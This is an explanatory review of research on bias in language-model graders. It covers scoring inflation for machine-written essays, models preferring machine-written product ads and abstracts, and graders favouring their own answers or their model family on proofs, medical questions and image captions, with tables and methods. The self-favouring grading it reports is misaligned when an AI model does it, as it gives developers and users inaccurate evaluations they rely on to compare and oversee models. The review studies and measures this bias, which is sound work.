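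The Qwen grader's scores for whether a review included the expected papers had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' scores. It did worse on how well the evidence supported the claims, on structure and on suggestions for further research, where it was poor at distinguishing good analysis from plausible errors. *LitReview Arena* suggests that it treated the fluency typical of models as a sign of quality.

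### An essay scorer that is not a language model

Automated essay scoring is much older than chatbots. The Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an admissions test for graduate schools, scores essays with both human raters and a program called e-rater. The Educational Testing Service, which runs the GRE, developed e-rater using human-written essays. It counts errors in grammar, punctuation and word use, and measures features such as word length and the number of sections in the argument.

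Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, had ten models write 200 essays each in answer to two GRE questions. Professional GRE raters scored them from 0 to 6 and did not know that a machine had written any of them. Then e-rater scored the same essays. Its average was higher than the raters' for every model:

| Model | Human raters | e-rater | Difference |
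|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.42 | 5.00 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| Bard | 4.02 | 4.71 | 0.69 |
| Vicuna | 3.88 | 4.55 | 0.67 |
| Mistral | 3.85 | 4.53 | 0.68 |
| Koala | 3.79 | 4.45 | 0.66 |
| Llama (first version) | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

The average difference is 0.77 points, or 0.61 without the first version of Llama. Human raters gave most of that model's essays a 1 or a 2, scores for writing with serious flaws, while e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5.

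E-rater raised GPT-4o's average from 4.67 to 5.32. A program that avoids the ends of the scale would have lowered that average towards the middle, though it would have raised Llama's, as e-rater did. Zhong and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that the essays have almost faultless language but shallow content, and that e-rater mainly measures language.

These figures show how much higher e-rater scored the models' essays than people did. The expert-adjusted gap also requires the same comparison for human-written essays, but the study does not give both kinds of score for those. Earlier research found that e-rater agreed well with human raters on human-written essays, so the difference there is probably small. If so, e-rater favoured the models by between half a point and one point.

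All ten models are now obsolete, so the result no longer measures how well models write. It is still useful evidence about graders, because e-rater is not a language model and so cannot be favouring text that resembles its own writing. A grader can favour machine-written text just by rewarding something that machines do well and that used to be a sign of a good human writer.

### Products, research papers and films

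The studies so far each used one kind of text. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used three and found that the gap depends heavily on the kind of text. The human-written texts were advertisements for 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. Five models wrote their own version of each, then read pairs of texts, one by a person and one by a model, and chose which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to buy.

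Laurito and colleagues also had people make the same kind of choice, without telling them which text was which. People judged only the texts by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The last column of the table is the pairwise counterpart of the expert-adjusted gap, in percentage points:

| Text | Written by | People who chose the model's version | Models that chose the model's version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
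| Product advertisements | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | +53 |
| Product advertisements | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | +37 |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | +17 |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | +11 |
| Film summaries | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | +12 |
| Film summaries | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

(The percentages are shares of choices, pooled over the people or models that made them.)

People usually preferred the human-written product advertisements, while models usually preferred the machine-written ones. For abstracts and film summaries by GPT-4, both preferred the machine's version, but models did so more often. For film summaries by GPT-3.5, there was no gap between people and models.

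The human baseline in this table is weak, and Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary. Only 13 people took part, with six judging each kind of text, and they were research assistants, not experts or real customers. A bigger panel would be unlikely to erase the gaps for products, because they are so large, but the gaps of 11 to 17 points for papers and films could well shrink or disappear.

How closely the human and model texts matched also varied. For products, the models worked from a list of features taken from the human's advertisement, so both versions described the same facts. For papers, they had the full text without the abstract, and were told to write an abstract of about the same length as the original because theirs had otherwise been two to three times as long. For films, they had only the title and year, and had to rely on what they had learned in training. A preference between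 two film summaries could therefore reflect differences in content as well as prose.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reproduced the original paper's figures from the public records of 21,828 valid choices. For product advertisements, each of the five models chose the version by GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 more often than people did, by 26 to 59 percentage points, so one unusual model cannot explain the result.

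The order of the two texts had a large effect on these choices. Laurito and colleagues controlled for it by showing every pair in both orders, but this also understates any real preference, because a model that always picks the first text will choose the machine's version exactly half the time. In the 27 sets of choices for which Żatuchin could check this, order decided between 8% and 84% of the pairs, with a median of 40%. The models' preference for machine-written text is therefore probably stronger than the table shows, at least among pairs where they responded to the content.

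The film results are also the least stable. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 judge GPT-4's summaries three times, it chose the machine's version in 54%, 66% and 70% of the valid answers. Most repeated runs differed by only a percentage point or two, but this 16-point range is larger than either film gap in the table. GPT-3.5's summaries are an exception to the general pattern because they show no gap, but that result comes from six people and the noisiest of the three sets of texts.

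### Questions with a right answer

All of these texts are open-ended. A short story or a research plan has no single correct answer, so a grader has to rely on its impression of the text, which polished writing can influence. A grader has less need to rely on impression when it can compare a sum or a legal conclusion with a reference solution. It is reasonable to expect a smaller bias on such tasks, but there is little evidence either way.

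The physics and literature-review results give slight support to the idea. The Qwen grader agreed most with experts on whether a review covered the expected papers, which is the easiest of its criteria to check. In the physics experiment, the bias was smallest on feasibility, though judging feasibility takes more than looking up an answer. Neither task has answers that are right or wrong as a whole.

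*BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, comes closer. These legal problems leave room for argument, but a solution has to apply the right rules to the facts. Human reviewers graded 30 human-written and 15 model-written solutions blind, and the paper compares their scores with an automated grader's separately for each group. On at least one part of the rubric, the automated grader gave all 15 model-written solutions the same score. It may have reached the limit of its scale, as Llama did with the short stories, or the solutions may have been equally good on that point.

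Correlations for each source cannot show which of these explanations is correct or whether there is a source bias. Detecting a source bias would require average scores. With those, 15 model-written solutions would be enough to detect a bias as large as the one in the physics experiment, but probably too few to detect a bias of a quarter of a point.

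## Do graders favour answers from their own model family?

Some graders favour answers from their own model family, but the preference is usually small once a study accounts for the quality of the answers, at about 0.03 or less on scales with a top score of 1. A study of olympiad proofs reported that an OpenAI grader favoured OpenAI's solutions by much more than this. But an Anthropic grader also favoured OpenAI's solutions over the other models', by almost as much, so most of that gap was probably not family preference.

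### Agreement cannot show who gains

Patwardhan and colleagues found that the GPT-5 grader in GDPval agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models. This could reflect self-preference or the difficulty of judging strong work. Difficulty probably doesn't explain all of it, because the grader came closer to the level of agreement among the experts themselves on other developers' models, including the strongest model in the test, Claude Opus 4.1.

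Even so, the agreement figures do not show whether the grader rated OpenAI's work too high or too low. A verdict counts as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if it prefers the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. With H for an expert's verdict and A for the automated grader's, the measure is:

agreement = 1 − |H − A|

The vertical bars discard the sign of the difference, so an error in the model's favour counts the same as an error against it.

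Averaging A − H for each model, without taking absolute values, would show the direction of the difference. If the average were higher for OpenAI's models than for equally strong rivals, that would suggest self-preference or family preference.

### Two studies of mathematical proofs

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, did look at the direction. They had eleven models make four attempts at each of the six problems in the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Four experts with olympiad experience graded the proofs, two to each problem. Each problem was worth up to 7 points, for a total of 42. Three models then graded the same proofs using the experts' marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a graded answer.

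Most of the proofs failed, and the experts gave the eleven models an average of only 4.6 points. All three automated graders gave higher average scores than the experts, and the table shows the differences in points. The last column is the expert-adjusted gap in favour of OpenAI, subject to rounding.

| Grader | Points added for OpenAI's four models | Points added for the seven other models | Gap |
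|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 8.5 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Claude 3.7 (Anthropic) | 16.0 | 11.2 | 4.8 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 15.3 | 13.5 | 1.9 |

Petrov and colleagues report that o4-mini gave OpenAI's solutions 41.3% more points, Claude 3.7 gave them 8.1% more, and o3-mini gave them 3.7% fewer. These figures do not match the raw gaps, which are about 60%, 27% and 10% of each grader's average score. Most likely, the reported percentages are what remains after subtracting the gap that chance could produce. If so, the negative figure for o3-mini means only that its gap was too small to distinguish from chance, not that it marked OpenAI's solutions down.

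The gap for o4-mini is hard to explain by chance. The three models it overrated most were all from OpenAI, and only three of the 330 ways to pick four of the eleven models give a gap as large. The gap is not mainly self-preference, because o4-mini added 7.9 points to its own solutions but 11.6 to o1-pro's and 10.2 to o3-mini's. The gap for Claude 3.7 is less certain, since 22 of the 330 selections match or exceed it.

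But family preference would not lead Claude 3.7 to favour OpenAI, and its gap is only 0.9 points smaller than o4-mini's. Petrov and colleagues noticed that o3-mini and o1-pro set out their solutions clearly, while some rival models wrote chaotic ones. Clear presentation could win undeserved points from any grader. Either bias would disadvantage rival developers, but only the part of the gap that other developers' graders do not share suggests family preference.

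That remainder is uncertain because it depends on a single outside grader that marked far more generously than o4-mini. The experts' scores are also imperfect, since the experts graded five of the models later, including o3 and o4-mini, and those solutions were not fully anonymous.

Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, carried out a much larger test with university mathematics. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs for 272 problems. The 48 expert graders, all with PhD-level training, spent over 1,000 hours scoring them from 0 to 1, and seven models graded the same proofs. The researchers then estimated how much extra a grader gave to its own family, after accounting for the experts' score and the grader's general strictness:

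| Family | Extra score for its own family | Probability of an estimate this far from zero by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | +0.0332 | below 0.01% |
| Claude | −0.0024 | 65% |
| GPT | −0.0086 | 5% |
| DeepSeek | −0.0141 | 0.9% |

Only Gemini has a positive estimate, and Gemini 3.0 Pro was also the only model that both wrote and graded proofs. In the other families, graders judged proofs by a different model from the same family, such as Claude Opus 4.5 grading Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Gemini result may therefore reflect a model's preference for its own proofs, in which case the study has no evidence that graders favour other models in their family.

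Gonzalez and colleagues call all four effects negligible, and they are small compared with leniency. Llama 4 Maverick, the most generous grader, gave an average score of 0.901 and passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts gave an average of 0.795 and passed 67.7%. But leniency towards every model does not change a ranking much, whereas self-preference can. The experts' averages for the two best models, Gemini 3.0 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, were 0.91 and 0.84, so a self-preference effect of 0.033 is nearly half the gap between them.

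The two studies of proofs give different estimates, partly because their methods differ. On a scale from 0 to 1, o4-mini's gap of 5.7 points out of 42 is 0.14, four times the estimate for Gemini. *QEDBENCH* compares several graders on the same proof, so a shared tendency to overrate clear writing largely cancels out. Subtracting Claude 3.7's gap from o4-mini's is a rough equivalent, and leaves 0.9 points, or 0.02 on the same scale. The kind of proof may also matter, because nearly all the olympiad proofs were failures, which gave graders more room to overrate them than the university proofs, two-thirds of which deserved to pass.

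### Ordinary questions and summaries

Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested nine older models on everyday work. Each model completed 596 tasks, mostly answering questions and summarising news, and then graded all 5,364 answers on six criteria such as helpfulness and correctness. Three trained people also scored every answer. The analysis gives separate estimates for self-preference and family preference, with one family estimate for each developer's models:

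| Grader | Its own answers | Other models of its family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | too high | too high |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | too high | too high |
| Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 2 | almost no difference | too high |
| Llama 3 70B | little difference | no clear difference |
| Llama 3 8B | too low | no clear difference |
| Mistral Large and Mistral 7B | little difference | no clear difference |

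The self-preference was around 0.02, on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1. Spiliopoulou and colleagues point out that when scores are this close, 0.02 can matter in a comparison between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Yet it is smaller than the Gemini estimate that Gonzalez and colleagues call negligible. The two papers seem to disagree partly because Gonzalez and colleagues compare the bias with leniency, while Spiliopoulou and colleagues compare it with the differences between models.

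The negative result for Llama 3 8B comes largely from one criterion, faithfulness, which measures whether an answer keeps to the information provided. People rated the nine models almost equally on faithfulness. The Llama graders gave lower scores than people did, particularly to their own answers, so they seem to have underrated their own answers on this criterion rather than in general.

For the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-preference was stronger on logical correctness than on the other criteria, so factual questions may not protect against the bias. A model that gets a fact wrong when it answers may well accept the same error when it grades. Most models also showed more self-preference when grading answers to open questions than when grading summaries, but the summarising tasks came from older public collections, which may have been in the models' training data.

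These estimates depend on the accuracy of the human scores. The three raters gave identical scores 81% of the time, but mainly because most answers earned high marks. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. The researchers also used a loose threshold for significance, under which about one in ten estimates would look like bias even if there were none. Still, the main pattern stayed much the same when they replaced the human scores with scores from models outside the family, and the estimates shrank only slightly when they removed the weakest models.

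The choice of comparison matters as much as the human scores. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had graders from four families of open-weight models, which anyone can download, choose between pairs of answers to general questions. The answers from a grader's own family came from a different model in that family. Counting a tie as half a win for each side, the Qwen grader chose Qwen's answers 62% of the time and the other families' answers 46% of the time. The Yi grader chose Yi's answers 49.7% of the time and the others 50.1%. By this comparison, the Qwen grader looks heavily biased towards its own family and the Yi grader looks unbiased.

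But Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. The three graders from other families chose Qwen's answers 54.4% of the time and Yi's 42.1%. Compared with those graders, the Qwen and Yi graders each favoured their own family by 7.6 percentage points, the Gemma grader by 8.4 and the Llama grader by 3.4.

Awuni and colleagues also collected human verdicts for some of the pairs. Among 248 pairs on which two people agreed, the odds that a grader would favour an answer were about 1.45 times as high when it came from the grader's own family. Accounting for which answer people preferred barely changed this ratio. However, the graders were poor, reversing their verdict in 55% of cases when the two answers swapped places. The study counted every such case as a tie, which makes any real preference look smaller.

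### Graders compared with one another

Other studies have no human scores for the answers and use the other graders' scores as the standard. They can show that a grader rates answers from its own family higher than the other graders do, but not which scores are right.

For *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), Koyama, Wada and colleagues had twelve models write one-sentence captions for 4,500 images. Each model then scored every caption twice, once with human-written captions for comparison and once without, which gave about 1.3 million scores. After adjusting for each grader's strictness, the researchers measured how far its scores for each model's captions were from the average across all twelve graders.

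Every grader favoured its own captions. Compared with human captions, the preference ranged from 0.49 standard deviations for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B. It was 0.55 for GPT-4o and 2.64 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full marks to one of its own captions that described pieces of wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who was not in the picture. Most of the other graders scored that caption below their own averages.

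These units do not show how many points the preference was worth. If the graders nearly agree about a model, even a tiny difference in scores can be three standard deviations.

Graders also tended to favour related models. Four of the twelve models, made by different organisations, use Alibaba's Qwen as their language component, and 9 of the 12 ratings they gave one another were above average. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later LLaVA models, whose developers had reused parts or training data from earlier versions. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from rival developers, also favoured each other. Koyama and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data may be one reason a grader favours a model from another developer.

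Of these studies, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) uses the newest graders. It compared two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. All eight answered 620 medical questions that American physicians had asked during their work. Each model then ranked the eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one.

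On average, a grader ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven graders did, and its family's two answers 1.27 places higher than graders from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that the family figure includes each grader's ranking of its own answer, so it does not isolate family preference.

However, the two averages together give a rough estimate of how much graders favour the other model in their family. Half of the rankings behind the family figure are of the grader's own answer, and half are of the other model's. If graders favoured only their own answers, the family figure would be about 0.6. It is 1.27, so they must have placed the other model's answer about 1.2 places too high by outside standards, nearly as much as the 1.4 or so for their own.

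Self-preference varied widely between graders. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers 2.94 places higher than the other graders did, GPT-5.6 Terra 2.22 places higher, and Qwen 3.8 27B only 0.32. In a second test, with 200 simulated doctor-patient consultations, the average self-preference was about half as large.

Physicians had not finished their blind review of the answers when the paper appeared, so some of the preference could be justified if a grader detects real merits in its own family's answers that other graders do not. The same objection applies to the image captions.

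Two smaller comparisons from 2026 found less favouritism. In *Re-Search* (2026), three open-weight graders rated their own families 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other graders did. One of them, Gemma-4-31B, also gave all models scores about 1.2 points higher. The Qwen grader scored its own family's model higher than the other graders did but still ranked it last.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 to grade explanations of how parts of a neural network work. Each grader scored its own family's explanations 0.05 or 0.06 higher for accuracy than the other grader did. For the quality of the description, the GPT grader scored GPT's explanations 0.10 lower than the Gemini grader did, but it was also stricter with most of the other explanations. The paper concludes that neither grader consistently favoured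 its own family.

### Why the studies disagree

The main studies differ in several ways at once:

| Task | Graders | Standard of quality | Preference for the grader's own family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (GDPval) | GPT-5 | Experts' verdicts | Direction unknown |
| Olympiad proofs | o3-mini, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 | Experts' scores | Large for o4-mini, but Claude 3.7 shared most of it |
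| University proofs | Seven models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 | Experts' scores, with several graders on each proof | At most 0.033 out of 1 |
| Questions and summaries | Nine models up to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Trained raters' scores | Found for GPT and Claude, not for Llama or Mistral |
| General questions, in pairs | Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2, Yi 1.5 | Other graders, with human verdicts on some pairs | 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points |
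| Image captions | Twelve models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Other graders | All favoured themselves, and some favoured related models |
| Medical answers | Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 | Other graders | 1.27 places out of eight |

Newer graders are not clearly fairer. GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 showed no preference for their own families' proofs, but the newer GPT-5.6 models had the strongest self-preference among the medical graders. The tasks were too different to tell whether the models had changed. A detailed rubric for each proof may leave less room for favouritism than a general instruction to rank medical answers, but the olympiad graders also had a detailed marking scheme, which counts against this explanation. Testing several generations of one family on the same expert-graded answers would show whether newer models are fairer, but none of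 these studies did so with recent models.

Some of the disagreement comes only from using different units. The medical graders' preference for their own answers looks large when measured in ranking places but small in points. Averaged over all eight graders, which cancels out differences in strictness, a grader scored its own answers 0.17 points out of 5 higher than the other graders did. On a scale with a maximum of 1, that is about 0.03, almost the same as Gemini 3.0 Pro's preference for its own proofs.

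Many of the answers were close in quality, so a few hundredths of a point could move an answer by more than a whole place. Five of the eight medical models had average ranks between 3.37 and 4.62, a range of 1.25 places. The family preference of 1.27 places is enough to move a model from the bottom of that group to the top.

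## How much of a model's preference for its own answers is bias?

Only a small part of a model's preference for its own answers is bias, according to the most direct test so far, which used models from 2023 to 2025. On most tasks, when a rival answer was better, the models voted for their own answer about 39% of the time. But they also voted for other models' equally poor answers about 34% of the time, so only about 5 percentage points of the 39 were specific to their own work. For some larger models, this difference was about 20 points.

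A model's preference for its own answers has two possible explanations other than bias. Its answers may be better than the others, or it may judge badly on the same questions that it answers badly. A model that cannot solve a problem will often write a wrong solution and then miss the fault in it, but it would miss the same fault in anyone's solution. Researchers have ruled out the first explanation in several ways, and the second only recently.

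### Questions with answers that can be checked

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used questions with answers that a program can check: 500 mathematics problems, 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions and a set of programming tasks. Eleven open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families answered them. Each model then compared its own answers with those of seven other models, which ranged from a very small Llama to GPT-4o. The judging model saw every pair in both orders and could call a tie.

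The informative pairs contain exactly one right answer. A grader's vote for its own answer is justified if that answer is right. The paper uses the term "harmful self-preference" for cases where the grader chooses its own wrong answer over a right one.

The models that solved more problems also chose their own answers more often, and this preference was mostly justified. The table shows the mathematics results for four Qwen2.5 models. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values learned in training.

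| Grader | Votes for itself, all comparisons | Share of those votes that were justified, where one answer was right | Votes for itself when it was wrong and the rival right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 94% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32% | 95% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51% | 98% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 97% | 86% |

The last two columns describe different sets of problems, so they don't conflict. The largest model was seldom wrong when its rival was right, so nearly all its votes for itself were justified. On the few problems where that happened, it usually still voted for its own answer.

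The 86% is less reliable than it looks because it is an average over seven rivals, and against the weaker ones the model made very few errors that the rival had avoided. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) later repeated the experiment in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, using a slightly different measure of the votes. They list only 20 wrong answers for this model and report a rate of 54%. The rates in the last column probably exclude ties, because the smallest Qwen model's rate would otherwise imply more votes for itself than the paper counts overall.

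Checkable answers rule out the first explanation, because a grader that chooses its own wrong answer over a correct one cannot be choosing the better answer. They do not rule out the second, because harmful self-preference can occur only on problems that the grader itself got wrong, and its judgement is least reliable on those problems. The method also does not measure self-preference in essays or advice, where two answers can both be acceptable and one still be better.

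### Reference judges

Open-ended questions have no answer key. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, replaced the key with the majority verdict of three reference judges from outside the comparison (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). Their measure, the DBG score, is a subtraction:

DBG = W(grader) − W(reference)

W(grader) is the percentage of comparisons in which the grader picks its own answer, and W(reference) is the percentage in which the reference judges pick that same answer. The difference between them is the expert-adjusted gap applied to pairwise grading, with models in place of the experts.

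Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers in comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B's. It gave them a win rate of 52.3%, while the reference judges gave them 54.5%, so its DBG score was −2.2 points. Without subtracting the reference judges' figure, Qwen could appear to favour itself mildly, because Llama gave Qwen's answers a win rate of 50.0%.

The score fell steeply as models got larger. On 500 general instructions, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points when compared with Llama-3.1-70B, and Qwen2.5-14B scored only 2.1. When two Llama models that had not been trained to follow instructions judged each other's answers, the smaller one scored 21.6 points and the larger one 0.4. Chen, Wang and colleagues therefore recommend larger models as graders.

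However, a tiny model can get a high score without favouring its own answers. Suppose its answers deserve to win 8% of comparisons, but it can't tell good answers from bad ones and picks winners at random. Its answers will then win 50% of the comparisons it judges, giving it a DBG score of 42.

Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, were not clearly fairer. Two that share a base model with Qwen2.5-32B scored 4.8 and 0.6 points, compared with 2.6 for Qwen2.5-32B.

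Differences this small are hard to interpret because the reference judges make errors too. In a check on 100 instructions, people preferred the larger of two Llama models 63% of the time, and the reference judges did so 66% of the time. People and judges gave the same verdict on 74 of the 100. An error of three points in W(reference) could create or hide most of the scores reported for large models.

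The check also could not show whether the reference judges favour a particular developer, because both sets of answers came from Llama models. Reference judges that share the grader's preferences will hide its bias, as experts can, and those that share the rival's preferences will exaggerate it. High agreement among the reference judges does not rule out either problem, because a shared bias would also make them agree.

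### Pairs of nearly equal answers

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove differences in quality before the grading began. Twenty models answered 100 general questions. Two other models, GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10 on five qualities, such as accuracy and clarity. The researchers averaged each answer's scores and treated two answers to the same question as equal if their averages were no more than 0.25 points apart.

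For example, one question was how to clean a showerhead easily. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both suggested tying a bag of vinegar around it. Their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375, so they formed an equal pair.

Each model then compared its own answers with equal answers from the others, twice per pair, with the order reversed the second time. A vote for itself counted only if it chose its own answer both times. An impartial grader would therefore choose itself in fewer than half of the pairs, because some of its verdicts would change with the order. To find the right baseline, the researchers had the same grader compare equal answers from two other models, and counted how often it chose one of them, designated in advance, both times. The bias is the difference between the two rates:

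bias = rate for its own answers − baseline rate

The researchers also gave each grader 100 pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points, to check that it could recognise a clearly better answer. Thirteen of the 20 models chose correctly at least 80% of the time. These are six of the thirteen:

| Grader | Correct on clearly unequal pairs | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Bias in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
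| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 87% | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 86% | 50.4% | 41.5% | +9.0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 85% | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

(Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.)

More capable models were not fairer. Of the thirteen that passed the check, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four favoured other models' answers by more than 8, and three fell in between. The average size of the bias, regardless of direction, was about 13 points among these models and 8 among the seven that failed. The weaker models could show less bias because several of them rarely chose the same answer in both orders. Yang and colleagues also found no clear relationship between the quality of a model's own answers and its bias.

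Two of the seven that failed, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, did about as well as chance on the clearly unequal pairs. Both are strong reasoning models, so they may have failed because the test required a single-letter verdict.

The pairs are less equal in quality than the 0.25-point limit suggests. GPT-5 Chat's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the limit. Three human experts also sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, and their groups agreed with the automated method on about 80% of pairs, although the researchers had picked difficult cases.

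Errors in the scores could make Claude seem biased in either direction. If the two scoring models overrate Claude's answers, they will match those answers with better ones. Claude will then seem biased against itself when it chooses the better answer.

Yang and colleagues intend the baseline to remove general preferences, such as a liking for long answers. But it averages over long and short answers from many other models, so these preferences largely cancel out within it. If every grader prefers LongCat's style, LongCat will choose its own answers more often than the baseline even if it doesn't favour them for being its own.

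Comparing several graders on the same answer avoids this problem. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, even models whose answers ranked among the weakest ranked their own answers higher than the other graders did. Neither the quality of the answers nor their general appeal can explain that difference. However, each model might write and grade by the same unusual standards, and so favour any answer that meets them, whoever wrote it.

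### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

Roytburg and colleagues tested the second explanation, poor judgement, directly. They start by splitting a grader's bias into two kinds of error:

bias = (1 − A) × U − A × (1 − R)

A is the share of comparisons in which the model's answer is better. U is how often the model picks its own answer when that answer is worse, and R is how often it does so when its answer is better. The first term, (1 − A) × U, is unearned credit, the share of comparisons in which the model wrongly picks its own answer. The second, A × (1 − R), is unrecognised merit, the share in which it wrongly picks the other answer.

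Suppose a model grades 100 comparisons between its own answers and other answers, and its own answer is better in 60 of them. It picks its own answer in 90% of those 60 and in 40% of the rest, which is 54 plus 16, or 70 in all. Its bias is therefore 70% minus 60%, or 10 percentage points. It wrongly chose its own answer 16 times and wrongly rejected it 6 times, and the bias is the difference between the two.

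The formula shows why the first two studies seem to disagree about the effect of model size. The harmful self-preference that Chen, Wei and colleagues measured corresponds to U, while the DBG score corresponds to the whole bias. Suppose a large model deserves to win 90% of comparisons, and votes for itself in 95% of those and 80% of the rest. Its U is 80%, but its bias is only 8 − 4.5 = 3.5 points, because few of its answers are inferior. A small model that deserves to win 20% of comparisons and always guesses at random has a lower U of 50%, but its bias is 40 − 10 = 30 points.

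Unearned credit and unrecognised merit can also both be large and cancel out, which leaves a bias near zero.

### Another model's equally bad answer

Unearned credit for a grader's own answers is evidence of favouritism only if it would not give the same credit to other models' answers. For each of the grader's inferior answers, Roytburg and colleagues therefore looked for another model's answer to the same question that had lost to the same rival answer. They then had the grader compare that model's answer with the rival answer, so that neither option was its own.

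The model in the example votes for its own inferior answer 40% of the time. Suppose it votes for another model's equally inferior answer 35% of the time. Then only 5 of the 40 percentage points are specific to its own answers. Since 40% of its comparisons involve an inferior answer of its own, those 5 points account for 2 of the 16 percentage points of unearned credit.

The researchers applied this control to data and methods from four earlier studies, including both papers by Chen and colleagues. The table gives averages over the graders tested on each task, calculated from the paper's results for individual models. Each rate is the average probability that a grader votes for an answer. The last column counts the results where chance alone would produce a preference at least that large less than 5% of the time.

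| Task | Votes for its own inferior answer | Votes for another model's | Difference in points | Results with clear self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 39.4% | 37.4% | +2.0 | 2 of 11 |
| Factual multiple choice | 49.1% | 42.2% | +6.9 | 7 of 11 |
| Programming | 32.7% | 28.3% | +4.4 | 7 of 11 |
| Reading comprehension | 32.9% | 35.5% | −2.5 | 1 of 3 |
| General instructions | 38.4% | 31.8% | +6.6 | 5 of 8 |
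| Translation | 32.2% | 27.5% | +4.8 | 3 of 3 |
| Truthfulness | 35.0% | 23.9% | +11.0 | 3 of 3 |
| News summaries | 48.3% | 69.0% | −20.7 | 0 of 4 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had the very high DBG score, was guessing. On general instructions, it voted for its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time and for other models' inferior answers 50.0% of the time.

Self-preference was clearer in larger models. On factual questions, the difference rose from 2.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B to 19.3 for Qwen2.5-72B, and it was 23.3 for Llama-3.3-70B. The larger Qwen model gave fewer inferior answers on this task (50, compared with 173), but not few enough to offset its stronger favouritism. Multiplying each model's number of inferior answers by its difference gives about ten extra votes for the larger model and five for the smaller.

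### What the 89.6% means

The best-known figure from *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* is 89.6%, but accounts of it differ. The abstract says that 51% of earlier examples remain statistically significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which seems to mean that most self-preference survives the control. The introduction says that the grader's uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference. A summary for general readers on the conference page says that true self-preference is absent in 89.6% of reported instances.

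The detailed results support the introduction. For each combination of model and task, they give the percentage by which the model's votes for its own inferior answers fall once its votes for the matched answers are subtracted. This reduction averages 89.6% over the 50 combinations outside news summaries, which leaves an average of 10.4%.

Clear self-preference remained in 28 of the 54 combinations, so the average reduction is not the share of cases in which it disappeared. The average also makes the graders look slightly less biased than they are, because a reduction can exceed 100% when a model votes for other models' inferior answers more often than for its own. These cases partly offset the models that do favour themselves. The average rate itself falls from 38.8% to 4.8%, a reduction of 88%.

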